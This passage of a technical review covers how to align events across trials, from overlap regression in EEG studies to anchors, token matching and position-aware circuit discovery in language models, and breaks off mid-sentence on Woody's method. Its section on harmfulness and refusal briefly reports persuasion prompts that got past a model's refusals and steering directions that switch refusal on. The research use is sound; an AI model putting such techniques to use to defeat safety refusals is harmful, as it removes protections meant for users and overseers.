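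The window also depends on the anchor. Most of the response to a stimulus comes after it, but a window around a button press has to start well before the press. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* (2026) uses a window of 700 milliseconds on either side of each event in its checks for overlap.

### Separating responses that overlap

Lining up the trials at the button press does not remove the brain's response to the stimulus, which often overlaps with the press. In an example from *Brain responses vary in duration* (2025), people press a button about 430 milliseconds after a stimulus, but the brain's response to it lasts more than 600 milliseconds.

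Overlap can produce false differences between conditions. Ehinger and Dimigen simulated an experiment in which people sort pictures into faces and houses, and are faster with faces. Because the button press comes sooner for faces, the activity around it overlaps more with the response to the picture, and the averages differ even at moments when the underlying responses are the same. Correcting for overlap can also change a study's results. *Neural correlates of error-monitoring and mindset* (2021) examines brain responses to mistakes, timed from the button press. After an older correction for overlap, the early error response peaked 33 milliseconds later, and a link between a later error response and people's mindset was no longer significant (p = 0.117).

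Smith and Kutas (2015), in *Regression-based estimation of ERP waveforms*, separate the responses with a single regression on the continuous recording. They assume that the voltage at any moment is the sum of the responses to all recent events:

$$y(t) = \sum_i s(t-a_i) + \sum_j b(t-r_j) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $s$ is the response to a stimulus, $b$ is the response around a button press, $a_i$ and $r_j$ are the times of the stimuli and presses, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In matrix form this is $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where the vector $\beta$ lists the unknown values of both waveforms. The design matrix $X$ has one row for each moment of the recording and one column for each latency relative to each kind of event. An entry is 1 if that moment falls at that latency from an event of that kind, and 0 otherwise.

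A small example shows how this works. Take one sample every 100 milliseconds, and let the stimulus response last three samples, $s_0, s_1, s_2$, and the button response two, $b_0, b_1$. The press comes one sample after the stimulus on the first trial and two samples after it on the second. Without noise, the recordings might be 2, 11, 5 and 2, 6, 9, 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\11\\5\\2\\6\\9\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&1\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s_0\\s_1\\s_2\\b_0\\b_1\end{pmatrix}$$

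On the second trial, the person has not yet pressed the button one sample after the stimulus, so $s_1 = 6$. At the same latency on the first trial, $s_1 + b_0 = 11$, so $b_0 = 5$. The remaining rows give $s_0 = 2$, $s_2 = 4$ and $b_1 = 1$. The true stimulus response is therefore 2, 6, 4, whereas the stimulus-locked average over the same three samples is 2, 8.5, 7. In a real recording, noise means that no solution fits exactly, and the regression chooses the waveforms with the smallest total squared error:

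$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The solution depends on the two trials having different intervals between stimulus and press. If the press always came one sample after the stimulus, the columns for $s_1$ and $b_0$ would be identical. Adding 3 to $s_1$ and subtracting 3 from $b_0$ would then fit equally well, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. Ehinger and Dimigen say that the overlap, the order of events, or both must vary. Smith and Kutas add that if the interval is fixed but the stimuli differ in some property, such as contrast, the regression can still recover the effect of that property, but not the waveform that all the stimuli share.

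They tested this with simulated recordings of 2,000 stimuli, presented 200 to 400 milliseconds apart. Each response lasted 1,100 milliseconds, so nearly four overlapped at any moment on average. Ordinary averaging gave the wrong waveform, but the regression recovered the true one. They also applied the regression to 673 real trials from seven people who had to press a button as quickly as possible. The best fit included a large positive response that was locked to the button press and began somewhat before it.

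The choice of window matters more in the regression than in ordinary averaging, where a short window normally just cuts off the end of a curve. The regression treats every response as zero outside its window, so it may assign any part of the response that falls outside to another event.

### When the signal stretches between two anchors

The regression also assumes that each response keeps its shape whatever the interval between events, which is doubtful for decisions. The centro-parietal positivity (CPP) is a voltage over the top and back of the head that rises as a person decides, and many researchers take it as a sign that the brain is accumulating evidence. Frömer and colleagues (2024) applied the regression to three datasets on perceptual decisions. After they removed the part locked to the stimulus, differences in the CPP before people responded were no longer significant, and they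 concluded that overlap had caused the differences.

O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, tested this inference on a simulated signal that ramps up from the stimulus until the response. This signal lasts longer on slow trials, so it has no fixed waveform relative to either event. The regression assigned the beginning of the ramp to the stimulus and the end to the response. Removing the stimulus part greatly reduced the real difference between fast and slow trials. Removing both parts left almost nothing, so a small remainder does not rule out a ramp.

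Frömer and colleagues had noted from their own simulations that the two parts still add up to the original signal. O'Connell and colleagues reply that this doesn't help if researchers test each part separately, because the split weakens the effect in both. O'Connell's group has long argued that the CPP reflects accumulation, and their simulation shows that this regression can't rule that out, though it doesn't prove it. The variation in timing that makes the separation possible may also come with variation in how long the responses last, a general difficulty described in *Brain responses vary in duration*.

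A similar regression could, in principle, separate the effects of two tokens on a network's activations, such as the repeated "John" and the final "to" in the name-completion task, though for now this is only an analogy. It would need prompts in which the distance between the two tokens varies, but prompts from a single template, which are the easiest to line up, often keep it constant. It would also assume that the tokens' effects add up, which isn't generally true in a transformer. An attention head's weights sum to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. Patching can test a token's effect without that assumption, so the regression would be more useful for describing large collections of text than for establishing causes.

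### Anchors in a language model

The choice of anchor in a prompt also determines what the model can know at that point, because attention only reaches backwards.

The usual anchor is the last token of the prompt. The model is about to answer at that point, so this anchor resembles a button press. Information about the coming answer may already have replaced information about the input there.

To study what a model retrieves about a person or place, it makes more sense to count from the last token of the name. "Eiffel Tower" takes more than one token, and the model can't use the whole name until it reaches the end. Counting from the first token would compare complete one-token names with the beginnings of longer ones. For a request to a chatbot, the corresponding anchor is the last token of the instruction. Chat software then adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn,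 and these can also be anchors. In generated text, a researcher can also count from something the model writes, such as the word "Wait".

Any such anchor lines up only the tokens close to it. Matching all the parts of two prompts requires a label for each part.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that moving the anchor by a few tokens can change a study's results. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction" in activation space that makes a chat model more likely to decline a request. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented whether the request was harmful.

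Zhao and colleagues compared two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. The model has access to the entire instruction at both positions. They had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the formatting tokens were removed, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms on those tokens.

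Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues also collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to the cluster for refused harmful instructions or the cluster for accepted harmless ones.

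| Exception | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to harmful, refused | closer to harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | closer to harmless, accepted | closer to harmful, refused |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. In an online post, Zhao and colleagues report that none of the other nearby tokens they checked showed the harmfulness pattern. Someone who read only the last token of the prompt, as is usual, would have found a direction that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, and could easily have mistaken this refusal direction for a harmfulness direction.

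They also calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless instructions made the models refuse them, so refusals alone were not enough to show that the two directions have different effects.

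Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether an instruction could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, such as a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is the better evidence, because the harmfulness direction had produced refusals before and now produced an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because it was the correct answer but is also a word that models use to refuse. The refusal direction also moved the answer to "No" for harmful instructions, which suggests that it promotes such words whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues accept in the comments on their post that the direction mainly brings out refusal words and may not represent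 declining to answer in a deeper sense.

On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. But *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that directions like this can depend on particular words or sentence structures. Harmful instructions probably share some vocabulary whether or not a model refuses them, so the clusters alone don't show that the model represents harm as such.

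### Before a model changes course

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts backwards from an event in a model's own output called backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. Models trained to write out their reasoning often do this. The team gave 300 prompts in ten categories to one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and had GPT-4o mark the sentences where the DeepSeek model backtracked.

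They then computed a difference-of-means direction by averaging the model's activations over a window of tokens at a fixed distance from each backtracking event and subtracting the average over the whole dataset. They did this for several windows, then steered the model by adding each direction to its activations while it wrote, and measured how often it produced "wait" or "hmm".

The best window ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking began, using activations at layer 10 of 32, and worked better than a window at the event itself. This makes sense if the earlier window captures what leads to backtracking, since activations at the word "Wait" also reflect that the model is already writing it. The direction did not directly raise the scores of words such as "wait" and "but".

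Ward and colleagues note that this window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. Sentences differ in length, so if the relevant step happens where that sentence starts, counting back a fixed number of tokens locates it only approximately. Counting from the start of the sentence might give a cleaner direction.

They also fed the same texts to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that the reasoning model was trained from. Its activations gave a similar direction (cosine similarity of about 0.74), and adding that direction to the reasoning model caused about as much backtracking. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. They interpret this to mean that the later training put an existing representation to a new use. However, they tested only one reasoning model, and adding random noise also made it write "Wait" more often, though the increase was smaller than with the direction.

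The anchor was hard to detect. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed with 63% of the sentences that the keyword search labeled as backtracking, and the search found 65% of those that GPT-4o had marked. The researchers read the sentences themselves and accepted about 83% of the keyword matches, so some of the disagreement came from GPT-4o's mistakes. False anchors weaken or distort a difference of means, just as scattered positions do.

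### When the anchor is an output

The process under study produces both the button press and the "Wait", so choosing runs that contain such an event also selects some computations over others. This can mislead even if every event is marked correctly.

Different computations can lead to the same output. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs contain signal A and 10 contain signal B, with one run containing both, and that either signal is enough to make the model backtrack. The model then backtracks in 19 runs. Comparing the average activations in those runs with the average over all 100 gives a direction that mixes A and B equally, although 18 of the 19 runs contain only one of them. Selecting the runs that backtrack also makes A and B appear negatively correlated, although they are independent over all 100 runs. Among the 19, B appears in only one of the ten runs with A and in all nine without it. Ward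 and colleagues suspect that the direction they found in their backtracking study is one of several triggers, so these problems may apply there.

Selection can also create a build-up. Suppose a counter starts at zero and goes up or down by one according to a fair coin, and a process responds as soon as the counter reaches three. The last two steps before the response are always upward, because the counter must reach three from two, and it could only have come down to two from three if the process had already responded. A response-locked average would therefore show a steady climb just before the response, even though each step was equally likely to go up or down. The same effect can occur in text generation when the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities.

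Another difficulty is that runs without the output have no anchor, so they drop out of the average. Suppose a model backtracks in 20 of 1,000 sentences, and a signal comes before 18 of those 20 but also before 98 of the other 980. When we count back from backtracking, the signal looks almost essential because it is present 90% of the time. But backtracking follows in only 18 of 116 cases, or 16%, when we count forward from the signal. Ward and colleagues found that their direction was often active without backtracking, and that the model sometimes backtracked without it.

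The refusal result has a related weakness. The first word of the answer is computed at the last prompt token, so the model's activations there must differ, at least in the final layers, between prompts it will answer with "Sorry" and prompts it will answer with "Sure". Some grouping by refusal at that token is therefore unavoidable. The grouping by harmfulness at the end of the instruction is more surprising. Harmful instructions that the model accepted stayed closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. If they were milder than the refused ones, that would not explain this well, because milder instructions should have been closer to the harmless cluster.

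Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing runs based on something that precedes the output. With a language model, they could stop at the same kind of point in every text, such as the end of a sentence, record the activations, and generate a hundred continuations from each point. The share of continuations that backtrack would measure how likely backtracking was at that point, and the analysis would also include texts in which backtracking never happened.

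## How can prompts of different length and wording be given matching positions?

An anchor event gives each prompt one matching token, but to patch or average activations along a whole prompt, a researcher must decide which token of one prompt corresponds to each token of another. Some researchers use only prompts that already match, others label the parts of each prompt, and a few have trained a second neural network to choose the tokens.

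### Prompts built to match

Under full matching, all prompts have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same function in every prompt. Researchers usually do this by filling one template with words of equal token length. In the Greater-Than task, prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and a model does well if it favours two-digit endings above 41. Token 8 is always the last two digits of the starting year, so it makes sense to average the activations at token 8 over all prompts.

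When swapping words changes a prompt's length, researchers discard the prompts that don't match. *What's in a Name?* (2026) investigates how language models handle drug names by replacing real names with invented ones, which can split into a different number of tokens. The researchers kept only the 168 sets of prompts in which all versions had the same length and the replacement clearly changed the model's probabilities. This filter keeps positions matched for patching, but the names that pass it may not be typical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead alters each prompt only in ways that keep its length. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), matched pairs are practical for tasks built from prompt templates but much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps.

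When two prompts differ only by an added prefix, their tokens can be matched by shifting positions by the prefix's length. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a learned prefix of $m$ tokens in front of a logic problem, so token $i$ without the prefix matches token $i+m$ with it.

A constant shift was not enough for Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Their prompts ask a model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the deadlines and amounts take different numbers of tokens. But every prompt has the same section markers, such as TASK and CONSTRAINT. The researchers matched these first, along with the option labels, rewards and times, and then spread the tokens in between evenly:

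$$p' = a' + (b' - a')\,\frac{p - a}{b - a}$$

Here $p$ is a position between neighbouring markers at $a$ and $b$, and $p'$ is the matching position between the same markers in the other prompt, at $a'$ and $b'$. If the markers are at tokens 40 and 50 in one prompt and at 40 and 55 in the other, token 44 matches token 46. This simple warping function matches each section with its counterpart, but it stretches positions evenly within a section, whatever the wording, so a verb may be matched with an article.

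It is also easy to mix up token positions when they differ between prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes such an error in the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for interventions on language models. The code swapped the token positions of the two sentences in each pair. This made no difference on ten tasks, but on the other 19 the intervention read the wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

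### Five labelled tokens

Full matching was not an option for Wang and colleagues, whose name-completion prompts came from 15 templates. They matched only the tokens that seemed to matter, and labelled five of them by role:

| Role | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (the answer) | Mary, token 2 | Mary, token 3 |
| Subject, first mention | John, token 4 | John, token 5 |
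| Token after the first mention | went, token 5 | were, token 6 |
| Subject, second mention | John, token 10 | John, token 14 |
| End | to, token 14 | to, token 20 |

With these labels, a researcher can compare a head at the second "John" across both prompts even though the token numbers differ. The matching is partial because the other nine tokens of the short prompt have no label. Five roles were enough for a circuit that does the task well, but Wang and colleagues had to find them by hand. An automatic search that scores every connection at every token can't leave most of the prompt unlabelled.

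Sometimes the prompt format supplies the roles. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They divided each prompt into six roles: a fixed header, the image, a token that ends the image, the question, fixed instructions, and the token where the model answers. The question is one role, whatever its length. They learned which attention heads and feed-forward blocks to keep for each role separately, and replaced the output of each of the others with its mean for that role.

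The heads kept for the question tended to be in earlier layers than those kept for the answer token. On one model and benchmark, the resulting circuit needed 16.9% of the language model's computation, while an adapted older method needed between 35% and 43.5% to stay about as close to the original answers. The new method also trained on swapped images, so the roles may not account for the whole difference.

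### What pooling over positions changes

Automatic circuit searches have mostly avoided the matching problem by giving each connection, or edge, one score for the whole prompt. Some earlier methods tracked positions, but Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers had tried them only on fully matched prompts or on a handful of examples. Summing over positions is still common, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

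Summing scores across positions lets positive and negative scores cancel. It can also overestimate edges that have a small effect at every position. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3, so it ranks above an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other.

To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues first ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task by the sum of their absolute scores over positions and prompts, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel. They ranked the edges again after summing the signed scores within each prompt before taking absolute values, and counted how many of the top edges in one ranking were missing from the other. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with a ranking that used only the largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking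 method to different subsets of the data.

| Edges compared | Changed by cancellation | Control | Changed by overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the top 1% of edges therefore depends on the pooling method, over four times as many as change with the choice of prompts. This result comes from one small model and one task, and it doesn't show which ranking is better. The signed sum is the right first estimate of the effect of removing an edge at every position at once, but it is a poor guide to the separate steps of a computation.

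Attribution scores can be uneven along a prompt. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) don't distinguish between token positions, but the researchers also recomputed the attribution scores token by token for five models. Between 64% and 74% of the total was at the token where the model makes its prediction. The researchers noted that their signed scores can cancel across positions, and they left a search for position-specific circuits to future work.

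### An edge between two tokens

Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at every position. The attribution formula introduced earlier applies only when both components are at the same token, so attention heads, which connect different tokens, need an additional rule.

A head computes three vectors at each token: a query, a key and a value. Its output at token $t$ is

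$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The query $q_t$ and the key $k_j$ determine $\alpha_{tj}$, the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$. The value $v_j$ is the information the head copies from token $j$. The number $d$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the result into a form the head can add to the residual stream.

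An earlier token can thus affect the output in more than one way, and Haklay and colleagues score three edges for each pair of tokens. For the value edge, they replace $v_j$ with its value from a second prompt, such as one with different names. For the key edge they replace $k_j$. For the query edge they replace $q_t$, but only where it meets the key of token $j$. Each time, they recompute the head's output, now $z_t^*$, and estimate the effect on the metric $M$:

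$$g \approx (z_t^* - z_t) \cdot \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial z_t}$$

Suppose a head gives equal weight to two tokens with values 4 and 0. Ignoring $W_O$, its output is 2. Suppose also that the metric rises by 1 for each unit of output. If the second prompt changes the first value from 4 to 0, the output drops to 0 and the value edge's score is −2. If instead the new key raises the first token's weight to three quarters, the output is 3 and the key edge's score is +1. If instead the new query lowers that weight to one quarter, the output is 1 and the query edge's score is −1. The calculation inside the head is exact, so the linear approximation applies only to what happens after the head.

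Distinguishing edges by position makes the search much larger. According to *Beyond Patching*, GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges when position is ignored. With positions, Haklay and colleagues count an average of about 593,000 for a name-completion prompt, and almost 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

They build the circuit backwards from the model's output at the last token. At each step, they look at the edges that lead into components already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score, stopping when the circuit reaches a chosen size. They then remove any component that has no path back to the input. The result is a connected circuit, which they often would not get by simply taking the highest-scoring edges.

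Other researchers have applied the method to language models that rate texts, using the value edges between tokens (*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). Some of their prompt pairs raise the rating and others lower it, so the researchers reverse the sign for one group to keep the scores from cancelling in the average.

### From tokens to spans

Scores for individual tokens can't be averaged across prompts until the tokens' positions correspond. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of roles used to divide every prompt into spans of neighbouring tokens. Each token belongs to exactly one span, and the spans come in the same order in every prompt. Spans with the same role in different prompts count as the same position, whatever their length.

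In their example, the prompt is "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "war" is the subject. In another prompt, the subject is "Black Plague". Suppose that this takes two tokens, and that we want to score a value edge from the subject to the last token. If the edge scores 6 for "war", and 1 and 3 for "Black" and "Plague", the totals for the two prompts are 6 and 4. The average is 5, which becomes the score of the edge from the subject span to the final span. In general,

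$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $e$ is an edge between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token edges in prompt $x$ that run between those spans. The inner sum adds up the edges within one prompt, and the outer sum averages over prompts.

After choosing a circuit of span edges, the researchers map it back to the tokens in each prompt. If the circuit contains the edge from the subject span, they keep the edges from both "Black" and "Plague". They ablate the edges that the circuit leaves out. This example is only an illustration, because every event in the actual Greater-Than prompts has the same number of tokens. Only the other tasks tested spans of unequal length.

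### How well the circuits work

Haklay and colleagues studied name completion on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, Greater-Than on GPT-2 small, and Winobias on Llama-3-8B. Winobias tests for gender stereotypes. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must say who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but the researchers kept only prompts that the model got wrong, such as by choosing "nurse" here, because they wanted to find the components behind the bias. For each task, they found the circuit on 500 prompts and tested it on another 500.

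In every case, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness (agreement with the full model's final token) at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this advantage comes from the definition, since a circuit that ignores position must keep an edge at every token even if the edge matters at only one. But the smaller circuits still predicted the full model's answers on prompts that the search had not used.

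Small Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer, although the full model was wrong on every prompt. The biased answer became more common as the researchers added edges. This effect was stronger when the circuits distinguished positions. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers, but they did not examine individual components.

### A schema written by a language model

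Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the task and often of the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write it. They showed Claude three groups of five prompts and asked for a schema for each group. Claude then combined the three schemas into one while seeing all 15 prompts. In a separate step, it divided each prompt into the spans defined by the final schema, and a program checked that every token was in exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order.

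This was not very reliable. In three runs on the same set of name-completion prompts, 48%, 92% and 89% of the results passed the check. The researchers required at least 90% and usually reached that within three runs. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet this standard. These models are from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. When a person applied the same schemas by hand, the person and the model agreed on 81.5% to 100% of the spans, depending on the task.

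A language model that sees only the text can produce a sensible division that does not suit the network under study. The researchers therefore also gave Claude a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most influence the studied network's output. They calculated the saliency of each token as

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} M(x) \rVert$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the bottom of the network, and the gradient measures how strongly the metric reacts to a change in it. They turned these values into shares that add up to one and marked every token with more than the average share. For "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the mask marks the three names and "afterwards". They told Claude to give a token its own span if the masks marked it in many prompts.

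Greater-Than shows why this can help. Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span without the mask, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. The last two digits determine which answers are valid, while the first two only set the century, so a single span mixes tokens with different roles. The schema made without the mask gave lower faithfulness for small circuits but higher faithfulness for large ones.

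In the main results, schemas made with masks did about as well as human ones, and sometimes better. But the benefit was smaller in some repeated runs, and on Llama-3-8B the human schema and both automatic ones did not clearly differ on name completion. Masks seem to help most when a prompt's wording suggests a division that the network does not follow.

### Is the mask circular?

The researchers use the same metric $M$ to make the mask, to score the edges and, in the form of soft faithfulness, to test the circuit. A sceptic could say that they were likely to find important edges because they divided the prompt where the network was sensitive and then looked there.

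The 500 test prompts largely address this concern for the claim about faithfulness, because a schema and a circuit that fitted only the first 500 prompts would have done badly on them. The researchers also selected among repeated runs by how many prompts Claude had divided validly, not by how faithful the circuit was.

But both sets of prompts came from the same templates. A schema could depend on features of those templates, such as the word "afterwards", and still do well on the test prompts. A stronger test would be to write the schema and find the circuit on some templates, then measure faithfulness on others.

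Testing on held-out prompts also can't establish whether the roles are units in the network's computation. Any schema that isolates the influential tokens may give a small, faithful circuit, even if it divides the rest of the text arbitrarily. Haklay and colleagues compared their schemas with one another and with no schema. A useful further control would be a schema that isolates the same tokens but divides the remaining text at random. If this schema performed equally well, the meaning of the other roles would not explain the result.

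Another way to reduce circularity is to choose a location without looking at its effect on the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies whether models explain their own decisions correctly, uses pairs of prompts that differ in one cue. The researchers chose the layer where they could best predict the difference between the two activations from the cue, as measured on pairs not used to fit the predictions. They settled on this layer before testing any intervention on the final prompts, so they could not have picked it because an intervention happened to work there.

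### Where schemas fail

Name-completion prompts begin with either "Mary and John" or "John and Mary" and continue with "John gave a drink to". Because a token cannot attend to later tokens, an edge from the answer (Mary) to the first mention of the subject (John) exists only when Mary comes first. Averaging over both orders would combine edges that run in opposite directions, so Haklay and colleagues made two schemas, each with its own set of prompts. They could have put both names into one span, but that would have mixed the name the model should give with the name it should avoid. In free text, where parts can come in many orders, the number of sets would grow quickly.

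Adding up the scores within each span gives long spans an advantage. In the human schema for name completion, one role covers the rest of the opening scene, which is four tokens in the short running prompt ("to the store,") and seven in the long one ("thinking about going to the store."). If an edge scores 0.5 at each of these tokens, its totals are 2 and 3.5, and its average is 2.75. An edge from a one-token role that scores 2.5 in both prompts would rank lower, although its effect at a single token is five times as large. The advantage is greater for edges between two long spans, because the number of token pairs is the product of the lengths. Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a span, so a schema limits the problems of pooling to shorter stretches of text but doesn't remove them. Dividing by the length would not clearly be better, since it would dilute an effect concentrated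 in one token.

Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct schema for a task. In their main results for name completion on Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one. They suspect that the human schema suited GPT-2 small better than Llama-3-8B, since researchers had worked out the roles for GPT-2 small. A schema can't make two prompts comparable if the model processes them differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that the wording of a prompt template can change the circuit.

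Even a role that seems obvious may not be one unit for the network. In *What's in a Name?*, the researchers patched each part of a prompt in Meditron3, a medical language model. The largest effect at the first token of the subject was 0.0035, compared with 0.176 at its last token. A schema that treats the subject as one span would treat these two tokens alike. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked at the four formatting tokens between a user's request and the model's reply, all of which a person would probably label "end of turn". In their plots, the activations for patient and impatient choices overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens and were clearly separate by the last.

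The most important role also changes from layer to layer. In the task in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a model has to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence. Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in later layers. Reading one role at every layer would miss this change, but a schema can represent it because each layer has its own edges.

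Some effects can't be traced to any one role a person would pick out. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* tested whether copying in activations from a prompt without a prefix would undo the prefix's effect on the answer. In 24 cases where the prefix often changed a Gemma model's answer, copying the activations at all the prompt tokens in one layer undid 79% of the effect. Copying activations only at the logic problem undid almost none of it, and copying them only at the answer token undid about 1%. The effect may depend on the instructions around the problem, or on several parts together.

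There is better evidence for roles in small networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained to manipulate sequences of letters, and represents each sequence as a set of letters paired with roles. Editing the part of an activation that corresponded to one pair changed the output as intended with near-perfect accuracy. But these networks compressed each sequence into one vector, and the roles came from a model fitted to their activations. That is a much stricter test than dividing a sentence into parts that make sense to a reader.

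### Learning the position

Researchers can also let an algorithm choose the tokens. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. It learns a set of directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h \leftarrow \bar h + R^\top (R\hat h - R\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the activation in the original run and $\hat h$ is the activation in the other run. If the swap changes the model's answer as predicted, those directions carry the information. But researchers must specify which tokens DAS uses, so they either try many positions or rely on a convention, such as the last token of a name.

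In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to choose the matching positions. Its inputs are a description such as "the country of a city" and the activations of Llama3-8B on two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It gives every pair of tokens a matching score and outputs the directions in activation space to swap. Here it pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris", and after the swap Llama outputs "France". The two prompts can differ in length and in the roles their words play.

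HyperDAS was tested on RAVEL, a benchmark with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, objects and verbs. The score averages how often a swap changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. With a separate network for each category, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. A single network for all categories scored 80.7%. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training DAS.

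The chosen positions are harder to interpret than the scores. For city names of three tokens, HyperDAS took the information from the last token in at least 95% of cases, but usually inserted it at the second-to-last. If a fact has one location, HyperDAS should read and write it at the same place. When Sun and colleagues made HyperDAS treat both prompts alike, it chose the last token for both, and the average score fell to 76.9, almost the same as with fixed tokens. But this version scored much higher than fixed tokens on cities (84 compared with 67) and much lower on verbs (63 compared with 77).

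The position HyperDAS chose also depended on the layer. At layer 15, it mostly inserted information at the name. At layer 29, it often chose punctuation in prompts written as computer code, an unexpected place to find such facts. These positions may be where the model stores the facts, or they may only be places where inserting the facts changes the answer. Sun and colleagues worry about the same ambiguity and restricted the matching because a flexible enough matching can succeed without finding anything in the model.

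The 2026 work on locating information has not generally adopted learned token pairs. *PLOT* (2026) matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to candidate sites in a network, but it defines a site as part of a layer's activations and does not pair tokens. It uses separate data for building the match, choosing its settings and testing the result. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) learns which part of an activation to edit, but takes the token positions from a benchmark's fixed list and keeps the best one at each layer.

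## How can the moment of a hidden event be estimated on each trial?

Labels for tokens and spans depend on what a reader can see in a prompt, but a step in the computation may leave no visible mark. For example, when a model writes out a solution, no particular word has to appear at the moment its answer becomes fixed. Similarly, in experiments on human decisions, the experimenter knows when the stimulus appeared and when the person pressed the button, but has no external marker for anything in between. Electrophysiologists have therefore developed methods that estimate the time of a hidden event on each trial from the recording itself.

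### Matching each trial to a running average

The oldest method still in wide use goes back to Woody (1967), in *Characterization of an adaptive filter*. It assumes that the response has the same shape on every trial and that only its latency varies. It works as follows:

1. Average all the trials, lined up at the stimulus. This average is the first reference waveform.
2. Slide each trial along the reference waveform and calculate how well the two match at every shift.
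3. Take the shift with the best match as that trial's latency.
4. Shift every trial by its latency and average again. The result is the new reference waveform, and the procedure returns to step 2 until little changes.

If $x_k$ is the recording on trial $k$ and $r$ is the reference waveform, both with their means removed, steps 3 and 4 are

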